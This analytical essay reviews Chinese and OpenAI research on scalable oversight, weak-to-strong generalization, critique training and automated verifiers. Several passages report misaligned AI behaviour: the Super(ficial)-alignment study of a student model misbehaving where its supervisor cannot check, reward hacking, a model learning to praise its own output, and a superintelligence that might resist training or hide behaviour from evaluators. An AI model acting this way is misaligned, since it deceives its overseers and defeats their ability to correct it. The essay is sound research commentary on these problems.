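The method begins with a question, for which a language model writes a good principle and a bad one. The model that the developer wants to improve then answers three times, following the good principle ($y^+$), the bad principle ($y^-$) and neither ($y^o$). Next, a copy of that model learns to generate data by minimizing

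$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(x^+,\; y^+ \succ y^-) + \ell(x^-,\; y^o \succ y^+)$$

plus a small imitation term for each part. Here $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the question with the good or the bad principle attached, and $\ell$ is small when the copy favors the first answer over the second. Under the bad principle, the copy therefore learns to give the model's ordinary answer instead of a terrible one. The pairs it generates contrast an unusually good answer with roughly what the model would have written anyway, and the original model trains on those pairs.

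Xiang and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with reference answers. The method raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 20.6% to 35.0%. An older method that also uses contrasting principles but doesn't train a data generator raised it to 29.5%, and the existing preferences in UltraFeedback raised it to 22.0%. The official chat version of Llama 3, which had already been through extensive alignment, rose only from 20.1% to 25.6%. The official Qwen2 chat model improved on AlpacaEval, but its school mathematics score fell from 81.0% to 78.5%, whereas UltraFeedback raised that score to 82.3%.

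Xiang and colleagues write that the method needs no human annotation or external models. In the main experiments, however, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the principles, and it is about ten times as large as the models being trained. The comparison with UltraFeedback gives little evidence about whether the method can replace human annotators, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in that dataset.

### Verifier engineering

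*Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, November 2024) proposed a broader program called verifier engineering. The program began at a meeting between Hongyu Lin and Yaojie Lu of CAS, Bowen Yu of Alibaba, and Jie Lou of the social media company Xiaohongshu. All except Lou had worked on the survey.

Guan and colleagues divide the history of machine learning into three periods. Experts first chose by hand which features of the data a program should use, and later built large labelled datasets. Guan and colleagues argue that adding more labelled data has now reached its practical limits, because good human labels are expensive and foundation models increasingly match or surpass people. They see building automated verifiers as the next task.

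Verifier engineering has three stages. During search, the model produces candidate answers, either one step at a time or by exploring several branches. During verification, programs or other models check the candidates. During feedback, the developer either uses the results to retrain the model or leaves its parameters unchanged and gives it the results while it works. RLHF fits this description, with the reward model as the verifier.

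Developers usually need more than one verifier. For a goal $g$, Guan and colleagues write the overall reward as

$$R_g = F(R_{g,1}, R_{g,2}, \dots, R_{g,k})$$

where each $R_{g,i}$ is one verifier's result and $F$ combines them. If someone asks for a 200-word summary of a medical article, a program can count the words, a language model can compare the summary with the article, and a search engine can look up the drug names. $F$ then has to settle what happens if the summary is accurate but 40 words too long. Guan and colleagues appeal to learning theory for the claim that several weak verifiers can add up to a reliable one. That works only if the verifiers make sufficiently different mistakes, and the small models that researchers tested as juries mostly made the same ones.

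The research program keeps the survey's view that human labels can't keep up, and its main remedy, which is for developers to find signals that scale. But it classifies verifiers by the form of their verdict, how much of an answer they judge at once, whether they are programs or models, and whether they need extra training, rather than organizing methods by the survey's four sources of signals. Separating programs from models is an improvement, since the survey had put unit tests and simulated conversations in the same category.

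The new classification has a weakness of its own. It counts correct answers supplied by annotators as a program-based verifier, but a person has to work out those answers before a program can compare others against them. It also counts search engines as program-based, though they can return pages with false information.

Guan and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to choose verifiers for each request, resolve conflicts between them, and keep their knowledge up to date as the model improves. They also cite evidence that a verifier's score on standard tests is only weakly related to how well a model performs after training with it. This is a problem for their program, because developers would want to use those tests to pick verifiers. They say little about tasks on which nobody can tell whether the verifier is right, the hard case for scalable oversight. They cite the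 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, which the survey had omitted, but not for recursive reward modeling (RRM).

### Judging critiques of critiques

Lou also helped lead the survey authors' project that deals most directly with human oversight. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) start from the usual assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Since a critique also has to be produced, they suggest that judging a critique should be easier than writing one. The same argument applies to a critique of a critique, and so on.

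Suppose a model writes a proof that is too long for a person to review. According to one critique, step 14 divides by a quantity that could be zero, and according to another, the proof is fine. The person can settle this by looking at step 14. But if neither critique mentions the mistake, the person won't know which step to check.

In the experiments, a first-level critic reads two answers to a question, explains what is right or wrong with them, and gives a final answer. A second-level critic reads the same material plus two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques. Higher levels should do better simply because more work has gone into them, so Wen and colleagues compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. For example, two answers, two critiques and a second-level critique involve as many pieces of work as two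 answers and three critiques.

They first tested the idea without AI. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced annotators, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five types of Chinese exam. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Exam questions | Answering alone | First-level critique | Second-level critique | Vote among first-level critiques, equal effort |
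|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people became more confident. The average time on Chinese reading fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a second-level critique, but on mathematics it rose by about a minute.

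The last two columns matter most for the hypothesis, and their scores are close. Second-level critiques beat the equal-effort vote by 4.0 percentage points in mathematics, which is fewer than three of the 64 questions. They beat it by 0.2 to 2.6 points in three other exams, but did not beat it in Chinese reading. Third-level critiques, which the team tried on two exams, beat the best equal-effort vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. These results are consistent with critiques of critiques being easier to judge, but most of the improvement over answering alone could come from extra work and a second look.

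In the next experiment, the same people supervised two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on harder mathematics and English questions. The models wrote all the answers and critiques, and people judged only the last level. In mathematics, people got 43.8% right on their own and the larger model got 63.3%. People reached 68.8% when judging the model's answers and 70.3% when judging its critiques. So people who were much worse at the task than the model could still improve on its results, as scalable oversight requires.

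At the next level, accuracy in mathematics fell to 65.6%. The third level did worse than the second in three of the four combinations of subject and model. The exception was English with the larger model, where accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1% at the second level, then rose to 71.9% at the third. Each change probably amounts to a handful of questions, so the results don't establish a best number of levels, but they also don't support the idea that adding levels keeps helping. Wen and colleagues also didn't report an equal-effort vote for this experiment. People saw several of the model's attempts at each question, and a vote among those attempts might have produced part of the gain.

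The method worked worst without people. On most of the datasets and models Wen and colleagues tried, critiques at any level had trouble improving on the models' original answers. They then looked at harder questions, which a model had answered correctly in some of its ten attempts but fewer than 70% of them. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters scored 24.7% originally, 40.0% with a first critique and 34.7% with a second-level one. Selecting questions by their low scores probably exaggerates the improvement, because some of those scores were low by chance.

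A further test shows why extra levels helped the models so little. When one of the two answers was right, the critique by Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it did so only 1.1% of the time. At the third level, the figures were 52.3% and 1.3%. The model mostly endorsed whatever the earlier answers agreed on, so a shared mistake usually survived each level of review.

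### How this differs from recursive reward modeling

In both recursive self-critiquing and RRM, a person makes the final judgement using reports from AI. Both methods depend on each layer of evaluation being easier than the one below. Wen and colleagues compare their method to managers evaluating their subordinates' assessments, much as Ji and colleagues compared RRM to a corporation.

But RRM trains a new helper in each round, and its helpers divide the work. One might assess a city plan's traffic and another its road widths. In recursive self-critiquing, one model writes the critiques at every level without further training, and each critique considers the whole question again. Wen and colleagues describe this as a depth-first search, which follows one line of disagreement down instead of covering every part of the problem. They think this makes the method closer to debate than to dividing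 up a task, except that the judge can reject both sides.

Following one disagreement saves effort because nobody has to evaluate every part of a plan. But it also gives up the main advantage of specialized helpers, which might notice faults that a general critic would miss. No model in these experiments trained on people's verdicts, so none learned to write critiques that exploit people's mistakes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not eliminate reward hacking.

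They trace the main idea to a late-night conversation between Lou and Xing Yu, who both worked at Xiaohongshu. Wen and Xinyu Lu, another of the survey's authors, were interns there at the time. The paper cites the Peking University survey and two other references on the difficulty of supervising systems that surpass people. It doesn't cite the CAS survey, although Xinyu Lu and Yaojie Lu helped write it. Researchers usually cite their own survey when it is the source of an idea, so this project most likely came from somewhere else.

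### Training models to criticize

Wen and colleagues suggest that models would need special training to handle higher-level critiques themselves. Two other teams that included survey authors worked on such training.

Bowen Yu co-authored SCRIT, a January 2025 project by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Qwen team. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SCRIT as an attempt to address the problem of scalable oversight, for which it cites Bowman's 2022 experiment. The researchers found that a model asked to check a flawed mathematical solution often approves it. To prevent this, they first show the model a correct solution. The model then writes a critique and a corrected solution, and checks the correction. If the correction passes, the critique becomes training data, but without the correct solution,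 so the model has to learn to find mistakes unaided.

The team started with 665,000 solutions by seven models, kept 342,000 critiques, and trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on about half of them. The share of solutions with deliberate mistakes that the model corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On its own solutions, which matter most if a model is to supervise itself, its score rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%.

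Tang and colleagues argue that the method still counts as scalable oversight because nobody has to write example critiques. But somebody has to provide correct answers to check solutions against, and a supervisor doesn't have those for tasks that people can't judge. On school problems, 91.8% of critiques passed the model's check, but only 27.1% passed on olympiad problems, where critiques are needed most. Wen and colleagues cite the project under an earlier title, "Enabling scalable oversight via self-evolving critic". A later version dropped oversight from its title, as a later version of Aligner did.

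In July 2025, six of the survey's authors and three other researchers published further work on the subject, *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). *RefCritic* first shows that a critic can judge solutions accurately and still barely help a model improve them. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter critic to imitate good critiques, which raised the accuracy of its verdicts on solutions to a difficult mathematics competition from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the model that wrote the solutions revised them using this critic's advice, it got 15.0% right, compared with 14.4% without any critique. The critic often reached the right verdict for poor reasons or gave vague advice. It may also be less skilled than the 80.6% suggests, because a critic that rejected every solution would have been right about 86% of the time if the test included correct and incorrect solutions in the proportions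 the model produced them.

The team therefore rewarded the critic for the results of its advice as well as for its verdicts, using

$$R = R_j + \lambda R_r$$

where $R_j$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution, the other model revises that solution several times, and $R_r$ is the share of revisions that are correct. With $\lambda = 1$, a critic that rightly rejects a solution and gets two out of four revisions right earns 1.5.

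Revised solutions scored 18.5% when the team rewarded only verdicts and 21.2% after it added a reward for useful advice. With a stronger model, scores rose from 49.1% without critiques to 55.1% with the verdict reward and 56.3% with both rewards. So the reward for verdicts accounted for more of the improvement, even though useful advice was the project's main idea. On another year's competition, adding the second reward lowered the stronger model's score from 73.5% to 72.8%.

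This training also needs an answer key to calculate both rewards. RefCritic turns known answers into more detailed feedback, which may make the critic useful on problems without known answers. It is less clear how anyone would notice if it stopped being useful as problems got harder.

### From Qwen2 to Qwen3

Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), published in July 2024, a month after the survey, contains the clearest sign that the survey reached commercial practice. The report begins its description of post-training by contrasting Alibaba's approach with methods that rely heavily on human supervision. It describes the approach as one that "focuses on scalable alignment with minimal human annotation", and cites the survey for that phrase.

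The team used a tool called InsTag to label a large collection of instructions by topic and intent, corrected the labels by hand, and chose a varied sample. Qwen models made the instructions harder by adding requirements and then wrote several answers to each one. Human annotators ranked the answers.

The team used automated methods for tasks that require particular expertise, care or patience from annotators. In mathematics, a model attempted each problem several times. Attempts that reached the correct answer and that the model rated as reasonable became examples to imitate, and the team paired correct attempts with incorrect ones to make preference data. For code, models wrote both the programs and the tests. This saves annotators work, but a model that misinterprets the task can write a wrong program and a test that the program passes. Models also wrote small programs to check requirements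 such as a maximum length.

To teach creative writing, the team took good public-domain literary works and had models write instructions that those works could have answered. Humans had written the finished texts, so this method doesn't fit any of the survey's four sources very well. For safety, models wrote some answers that followed a list of principles and others that violated it, as in constitutional AI. The team then trained Qwen2 on more than 500,000 examples. In the last stage, the model answered each question several times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers for further training.

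This is alignment as the CAS survey uses the term, meaning post-training. Yang and colleagues want reliable data at lower cost, and their automated methods work best on mathematics and code, where a program can catch many mistakes. They don't claim to have solved the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its judges.

By 2025, models were producing much more of the training data. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), earlier Qwen models extracted text from documents and wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for pretraining, a use of models that the survey had not covered. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training. They learned from long worked solutions, practiced mathematics and code with reinforcement learning, learned to answer with or without lengthy reasoning, and did further reinforcement learning on a wide range of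 tasks.

The Qwen team trained its smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, a method it calls strong-to-weak distillation. The small model is first trained to imitate the large model's answers. It then generates its own answers, and training moves its predicted probabilities toward those the large model gives for the same text. This corrects the kinds of mistakes the small model makes. The team found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for small models and took about a tenth of the computing time. But distillation copies the large model's errors along with its correct answers, so any mistake in the largest model's training signal can spread to all the smaller models.

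*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a model that also handles sound and images, uses two kinds of reward that resemble program-based and model-based verifiers. Fixed rules score mathematics, code and instruction following, and the team expects well-designed rules to prevent reward hacking. Other Qwen models judge answers to tasks without clear criteria, where a judge's mistakes are hardest to notice. Language models also tend to favor answers that resemble their own.

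Even so, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes manual annotation as part of preparing about 30,000 problems for reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-VL team also ran small trials for each task and removed data sources that were unlikely to lead to improvement. Automated judges were still unreliable in 2026, when the *Qwen-AgentWorld* team had to rely partly on fixed rules after a model learned to praise its own output.

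### Did the survey guide Alibaba or describe it?

It is hard to argue that the survey influenced Qwen2, although the Qwen2 report cites it as the reference for the general approach. Alibaba can't have assembled half a million examples, then trained and evaluated models of five sizes, in the month after the survey came out. The report also credits the individual methods to earlier work, including a 2023 paper for selecting correct mathematical solutions and Anthropic's 2022 paper for constitutional AI. Keming Lu led the InsTag project.

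Lu and Yu co-wrote both documents, so the survey probably described, in part, work they were already doing. Writing it may have helped them explain that work or notice gaps in it. But the Qwen team would almost certainly have used most of these methods anyway.

The survey may have had more influence on Qwen3, which came out almost a year later. The survey had used "strong-to-weak distillation" as a heading for the same general approach, training small models to imitate large ones. However, the phrase is an obvious reversal of OpenAI's "weak-to-strong generalization", and researchers had been using the approach for about a decade. The introduction to the Qwen3 report names OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of what reinforcement learning can achieve, and doesn't mention the survey. Those models are a more likely reason for Qwen3's emphasis on reasoning.

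Companies outside China had the same incentive to save on annotation. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues at Meta (2024) aligned a Llama 3 base model using only 9,000 labelled examples, less than 1% of the usual number. The model generated its own questions, answers and judgements, and kept improving for ten rounds, while earlier methods had typically stopped improving after about three. Its performance came close to that of the official chat version of Llama 3. Meta and Alibaba pursued the same goal within months of each other, and the cost of annotation explains this better than the survey's influence does.

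The survey more plausibly guided later work on the CAS side. Hao Xiang helped write the survey, led *Self-Steering Optimization* four months later, and shared first authorship of RefCritic the following year. *Self-Steering Optimization* adopts the survey's categories and tries to fix a weakness in one of them, as one would expect from someone who had just spent months reviewing the field. But Hongyu Lin and Bowen Yu were the corresponding authors of both the survey and *Self-Steering Optimization*, so they may have planned the two together.

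## Weak-to-strong research at other Chinese groups

Several Chinese groups that did not lead the surveys have published on weak-to-strong generalization. Their work is a better test of the surveys' influence than work by the survey teams themselves, but OpenAI's December 2023 experiment is an obvious alternative source for their interest in the topic.

### OpenAI's experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues trained a large model, the student, on a small model's labels as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers and called its performance the ceiling.

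Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, gets 0. The PGR is unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling model have similar scores. If they score 78% and 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5. Calculating the PGR also requires knowing the correct answers, so nobody could do it for work that people can't judge.

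Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks converted to yes-or-no questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as strong, but close to nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Reward models in RLHF make this same prediction, so the method did worst on the task closest to alignment in practice.

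One simple change that helped was an extra training term that encourages the student to keep its confident predictions when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Passing the supervision up through models of intermediate size helped with chess, but hardly at all with language tasks and not with preferences.

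Students still picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also warned that the setup might be too easy. The large models had already seen human-level work on such tasks in their human-written pretraining text, whereas a superhuman model may not have seen any superhuman work.

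The models in that experiment are now several generations old, and researchers know more about when the method works. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found larger gains on tasks where the weak and strong models are less similar, which fits the earlier evidence that combining judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. According to its theory, the weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated, and the strong model shouldn't train on its labels for too long. By June 2026, *Trust Functions* (2026) had reported near-lossless generalization with a method that learns when to trust the weak model.

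### Mistakes the supervisor can't see

A good average score doesn't show where the remaining mistakes are. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), from Renmin University and Tencent's WeChat, asked whether a student might behave well where its supervisor can check and badly where it can't. In their example about identifying drugs, the student notices in training that the supervisor doesn't recognize amphetamine. It then misbehaves in a case about methamphetamine, which the supervisor doesn't recognize either.

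In the experiments, a weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless answers, using about 4,000 comparisons. The stronger model was also given a conflicting goal. In one version, the training directly rewarded it for harmful choices, and in the other, it also learned from 4,000 examples of helpfulness. To find the mistakes that the conflicting goal caused, the team looked at the cases that this model got wrong but one trained on harmlessness alone got right.

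The team counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right choice a probability of at least 75%. The deception score is the share of new mistakes caused by the second goal that fall in cases the student knows and the supervisor doesn't. If 30 of 100 new mistakes are in such cases, the score is 0.3.

With reward models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap between supervisor and student grew. The pattern was the same when the student was trained only on which answer the supervisor preferred, without the supervisor's confidence. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident didn't help. Putting an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the scores but left much room for improvement.

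"Deception" is a stronger word than these results support, because the score measures where the student's mistakes fall, not why they occur. If 30% of all test cases are ones that the student can answer correctly and the supervisor can't, mistakes scattered at random would also produce a score of 0.3. The team partly checked for this and found that as students became stronger, the deception score grew faster than the share of such cases, especially when the training rewarded harmful choices directly. But the supervisor's labels are also least reliable in these cases, so the student's correct answers may be less stable there, and a competing goal could overturn them without any strategy to deceive.

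Either way, a supervisor can't correct mistakes it can't recognize. *AI Alignment* had raised much the same problem about checking the results of weak-to-strong training, and this study found a way to measure part of it.

### From classification to reasoning

Most of OpenAI's tasks have only two possible answers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) tested whether the method also works when a model has to write out a solution to a mathematics problem. Yang, Ma and Liu work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

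Plain training on the weak model's solutions worked poorly. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on solutions from a Gemma model with 2 billion, got 10.0% of competition problems right, below the Gemma model's 11.6%.

The team's own method has two stages. In the first, the large model is given four of the weak model's solutions as examples and then answers the training questions. The team keeps the questions on which the two models reach the same final answer, and trains the large model on those solutions. In the second stage, the large model answers each question ten times. If at least six of the answers match, the team treats that answer as correct and builds pairs of better and worse solutions for further training.

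In one of their questions, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15. The large model answered 25, so its solution became the preferred one and the weak model's the one to avoid.

On school mathematics, the Gemma supervisor got 25.2% right, and plain training brought the large model to 29.0%. The new method got 56.0% after the first stage and 64.5% after the second. But the large model scored 56.5% without any training when given the four examples in its prompt. Most of the gain over plain training therefore came from letting the large model use abilities it already had. With better-chosen examples, the large model got 64.1% without training and 64.8% after training on the filtered data.

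The weak model did help in the second stage. With a different supervisor, pairs that included the weak model's solutions raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%, while pairs made only from the large model's answers lowered it slightly, to 62.4%. This agrees with the experiments on self-generated rewards, in which a model that learned only from its own majority vote mostly reinforced the answers it already tended to give.

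Competition problems were much harder to improve on. After the first stage, the three versions of the large model scored between 14.0% and 14.8%. In the second stage, one training method raised the scores to between 15.0% and 17.0%, while another lowered all three. The filter is probably the reason. On school problems, 88% to 92% of the answers on which the models agreed were right. On competition problems, the models agreed so rarely that the team had to add randomly chosen solutions, and only 25% to 46% of the training answers were right. Agreement between two models is therefore a good sign of a correct answer only on fairly easy problems, although a supervisor needs it more on hard ones. Even so, the final model did better on the two highest levels of difficulty than a model trained on correct solutions. The team attributes this to learning from wrong solutions.

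The last experiment was closer to the situation that worries people, because the supervisor, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, had not first been trained on correct solutions to similar problems. It answered 11.8% of 313 olympiad-level questions correctly. Its student, with 70 billion parameters, got 12.5% right after plain training and 15.7% with the full method, a difference of ten questions.

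The study didn't cover supervision of individual steps. In early trials, the weak model's steps contained so many errors that they helped little.

### Better labels from debate and self-knowledge

Other groups tried to improve the labels before the student learned from them. In February 2024, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, from Beijing Jiaotong University, described a way to do this with debate. One helper model defends a proposed answer to a science question and another attacks it. After several rounds, the weak model reads their final arguments and decides whether the answer is right, and the student trains on these decisions. The paper appeared two months after OpenAI's experiment and four months before the Chinese Academy of Sciences survey, so the idea of combining weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight can't have come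 from that survey.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) pursued a similar idea at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The strong model argues both sides, and a small model learns from correct answers with these arguments as extra context. The small model then labels new data to train the strong one. On OpenAI's language tasks, this worked better than training without debate, and combining several small models made better use of long arguments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) listed the paper under scalable oversight, alongside the work on critiques of critiques.

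Debate plausibly helps most when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues tested whether letting a solution's author reply to the critic helped. The reply made no difference with their usual judge, but it did help after they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. In the Alibaba experiment, however, the small model learned from questions with known answers how to use the arguments, so the result is less informative about questions that nobody can answer.

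In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (November 2025), the same three researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the large model knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the large model learns from its own answer instead of the weak label. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, which the method first adjusts slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

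The table gives the PGR on three of OpenAI's language tasks, with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising one with 14 billion.

| Task | Plain training | OpenAI's confidence method | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

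With the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, the selective method had PGRs of 0.65, 0.15 and 0.35. In that setting, OpenAI's confidence method did worse than the supervisor on BoolQ, with a PGR of −0.11.

The classifier explains only part of the improvement. Training it requires correct answers to another set of science questions, and that extra training helps by itself. A version that had the extra training but never used the classifier to choose labels recovered 0.64, 0.33 and 0.30. On the first two tasks, that accounts for most of the improvement over plain training.

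To be useful for supervising superhuman models, the method needs a classifier that also works on unfamiliar and harder questions. Lang and colleagues report that theirs generalizes to some degree. After training on one set of science questions, it ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time on SciQ. On school mathematics it did so only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 69% for a classifier trained on mathematics. This is a serious weakness, because a model will train on its own mistakes if the classifier can't identify them.

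Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that filtering out too many examples with doubtful labels can remove difficult ones, which the student may need in order to solve difficult problems.

### Zeng Yi's alternative

Zeng Yi, of the Academy's Institute of Automation, rejects the assumption in all these studies that the weaker party sets the goal and the stronger one learns it. The Academy's survey came from a different institute, the Institute of Software. OpenAI had used "superalignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions when they are much smarter than people. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) redefines superalignment as a process in which humans and AI adapt their values to each other.

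They argue that success with today's strong models may not carry over to a superintelligence, which could resist training or see no reason to remain a learner. It might also hide bad behavior from weaker evaluators, for which they cite the Renmin study. More fundamentally, they think outside supervision can pass on only the values contained in the supervisor's signals, so a system that obeys rules without understanding them will fail in situations the rules don't cover.

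Zeng and colleagues' alternative keeps outside oversight, with automated tools that find and explain misaligned behavior while people make the final decisions. They add what they call intrinsic alignment, in which developers would give systems a sense of self, the ability to infer what others think and want, and empathy. They model this on the evolution of morality in mammals, in which care for offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. They want developers to begin while AI is still controllable, much as one teaches a child.

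People would also have to change. Under the proposed principles, humans should respect the privacy of advanced AI systems, and those systems should keep humans safe. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a system that understands people well is also better at deceiving them, which is one reason they want to keep outside oversight. They don't promise that humans and superintelligence will live in harmony.

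This proposal doesn't supply a training signal. Zeng and colleagues don't specify what a developer should measure and increase to make a system more empathetic, or how to tell empathy from a skilled imitation of it. If people have to judge whether the empathy is real, they are weak supervisors again. The paper mentions earlier experiments in which agents with built-in empathy mechanisms put others' interests before their own, but it reports no new ones. Letting human values change also makes the supervisor's job harder. If people come to agree with a persuasive AI system after years of living with it, they need a way to tell whether they have learned something or the system has manipulated them.

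Still, the criticism of one-way alignment identifies something that PGR can't measure. PGR is measured against fixed correct answers, so if those answers reflected the moral views of 1750, a student that fully recovered them from a weak supervisor would score 1. Zeng and colleagues cite *ProgressGym* for a way to track how values change. Unlike the broader proposal, *ProgressGym* defines tasks that an algorithm can fail.

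### Which sources the papers credit

The next table shows where four of these papers say their problem comes from, and how they use the two surveys.

| Paper | Credited source of the problem | Peking University survey | Chinese Academy of Sciences survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Super(ficial)-alignment*, June 2024 | OpenAI's experiment | Cited for the meaning of "alignment" | Not cited |
| *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, July 2024 | OpenAI's experiment | Not cited | Not cited |
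| *Super Co-alignment*, April 2025 | OpenAI's definition of superalignment, with its experiment as a method to improve on | Not cited | Not cited |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, November 2025 | OpenAI's experiment | Cited for the meaning of "alignment" | Not cited |

All four start from OpenAI's work. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* likewise says that OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalization. None of the papers in the table adopts the Academy survey's view that amplification is an earlier version of the same idea.

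The two citations of *AI Alignment* show that the researchers knew the survey, but they don't give it as a reason for their work in either one. The absence of the other survey is more surprising. The Renmin study first appeared in the same month as that survey, so its authors could hardly have used it at the start, but they still don't cite it in a revised version that cites papers from 2025. Lang and colleagues, who work for the same company as two of the survey's authors, don't cite it either.

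OpenAI also published its code, which probably mattered more than how well anyone had explained the idea. Lang and colleagues built their selective method on that code, kept its default settings, and ran every experiment on one machine with eight graphics processors. Such experiments need no human participants and work with almost any pair of models, so a group could start within days of reading the paper.

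The paper by Zeng and colleagues is a partial exception, even though it cites neither survey. Its overview of scalable oversight covers amplification, recursive reward modeling, AI feedback, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and debate, which are essentially the five approaches in *AI Alignment*. Including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning suggests a link, because it isn't an obvious choice for such a list and OpenAI's own summary of scalable oversight leaves it out. Yaodong Yang and Boyuan Chen, who helped lead the Peking University survey, are among the paper's co-authors and probably brought the survey's categories with them. The paper also cites two of their group's later projects, Aligner and ProgressGym. But Zeng and colleagues use the list to describe methods they consider inadequate, and their own proposal comes from elsewhere.

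## Citations, teaching and rival explanations

The weak-to-strong papers from other Chinese groups mostly credit OpenAI with the problem they address. But a survey can influence people without giving them a project. It might supply the words a field uses, or be where students first learn what the subject includes. This kind of influence is easier to see across many papers than in any single one.

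### What citing papers use the survey for

Citation counts don't distinguish papers that build on a survey's framework from those that cite it only for a definition, so the citing passages are more informative. Among four papers by other Chinese teams that cite *AI Alignment*, only the one on critiques of critiques cites it in connection with scalable oversight. Two weak-to-strong papers cite it for the meaning of "alignment", and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) survey apparently cites it only to show that the subject is popular.

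Four papers are a small, non-random sample. Citations may also miss some of the survey's influence, because researchers usually cite a method's original paper. Someone who first read about debate in the survey would still cite Irving and colleagues for it. People could therefore learn a lot from the survey's technical sections without citing it for them, while its opening definitions could get more credit than they deserve.

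Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, use the survey's framework more heavily. They object to training AI systems to match observed human behavior, as RLHF does. The people who give feedback may differ systematically from everyone else, and they may tend to agree with whatever they read or prefer whichever option comes first. Collecting more feedback of the same kind doesn't remove these biases. Rodemann and colleagues prefer training on stated principles or correcting a system after deployment.

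They borrow a distinction from *AI Alignment* to separate acting before deployment from acting after it. In the survey, "forward alignment" means training a system to be aligned, which includes learning from feedback and therefore scalable oversight. "Backward alignment" means checking and governing the system through work such as safety evaluations and regulation.

Rodemann and colleagues start from a more mathematical definition. They treat alignment as any process that changes a model's parameters $\theta$ and takes account of the distance

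$$\lVert f(\theta) - g(\omega) \rVert$$

where $\omega$ is the target, such as a record of people's choices, and $f$ and $g$ put the model and the target into comparable terms. Forward alignment makes the changes before deployment. Backward alignment, in their version, changes the parameters of a trained model during or after deployment.

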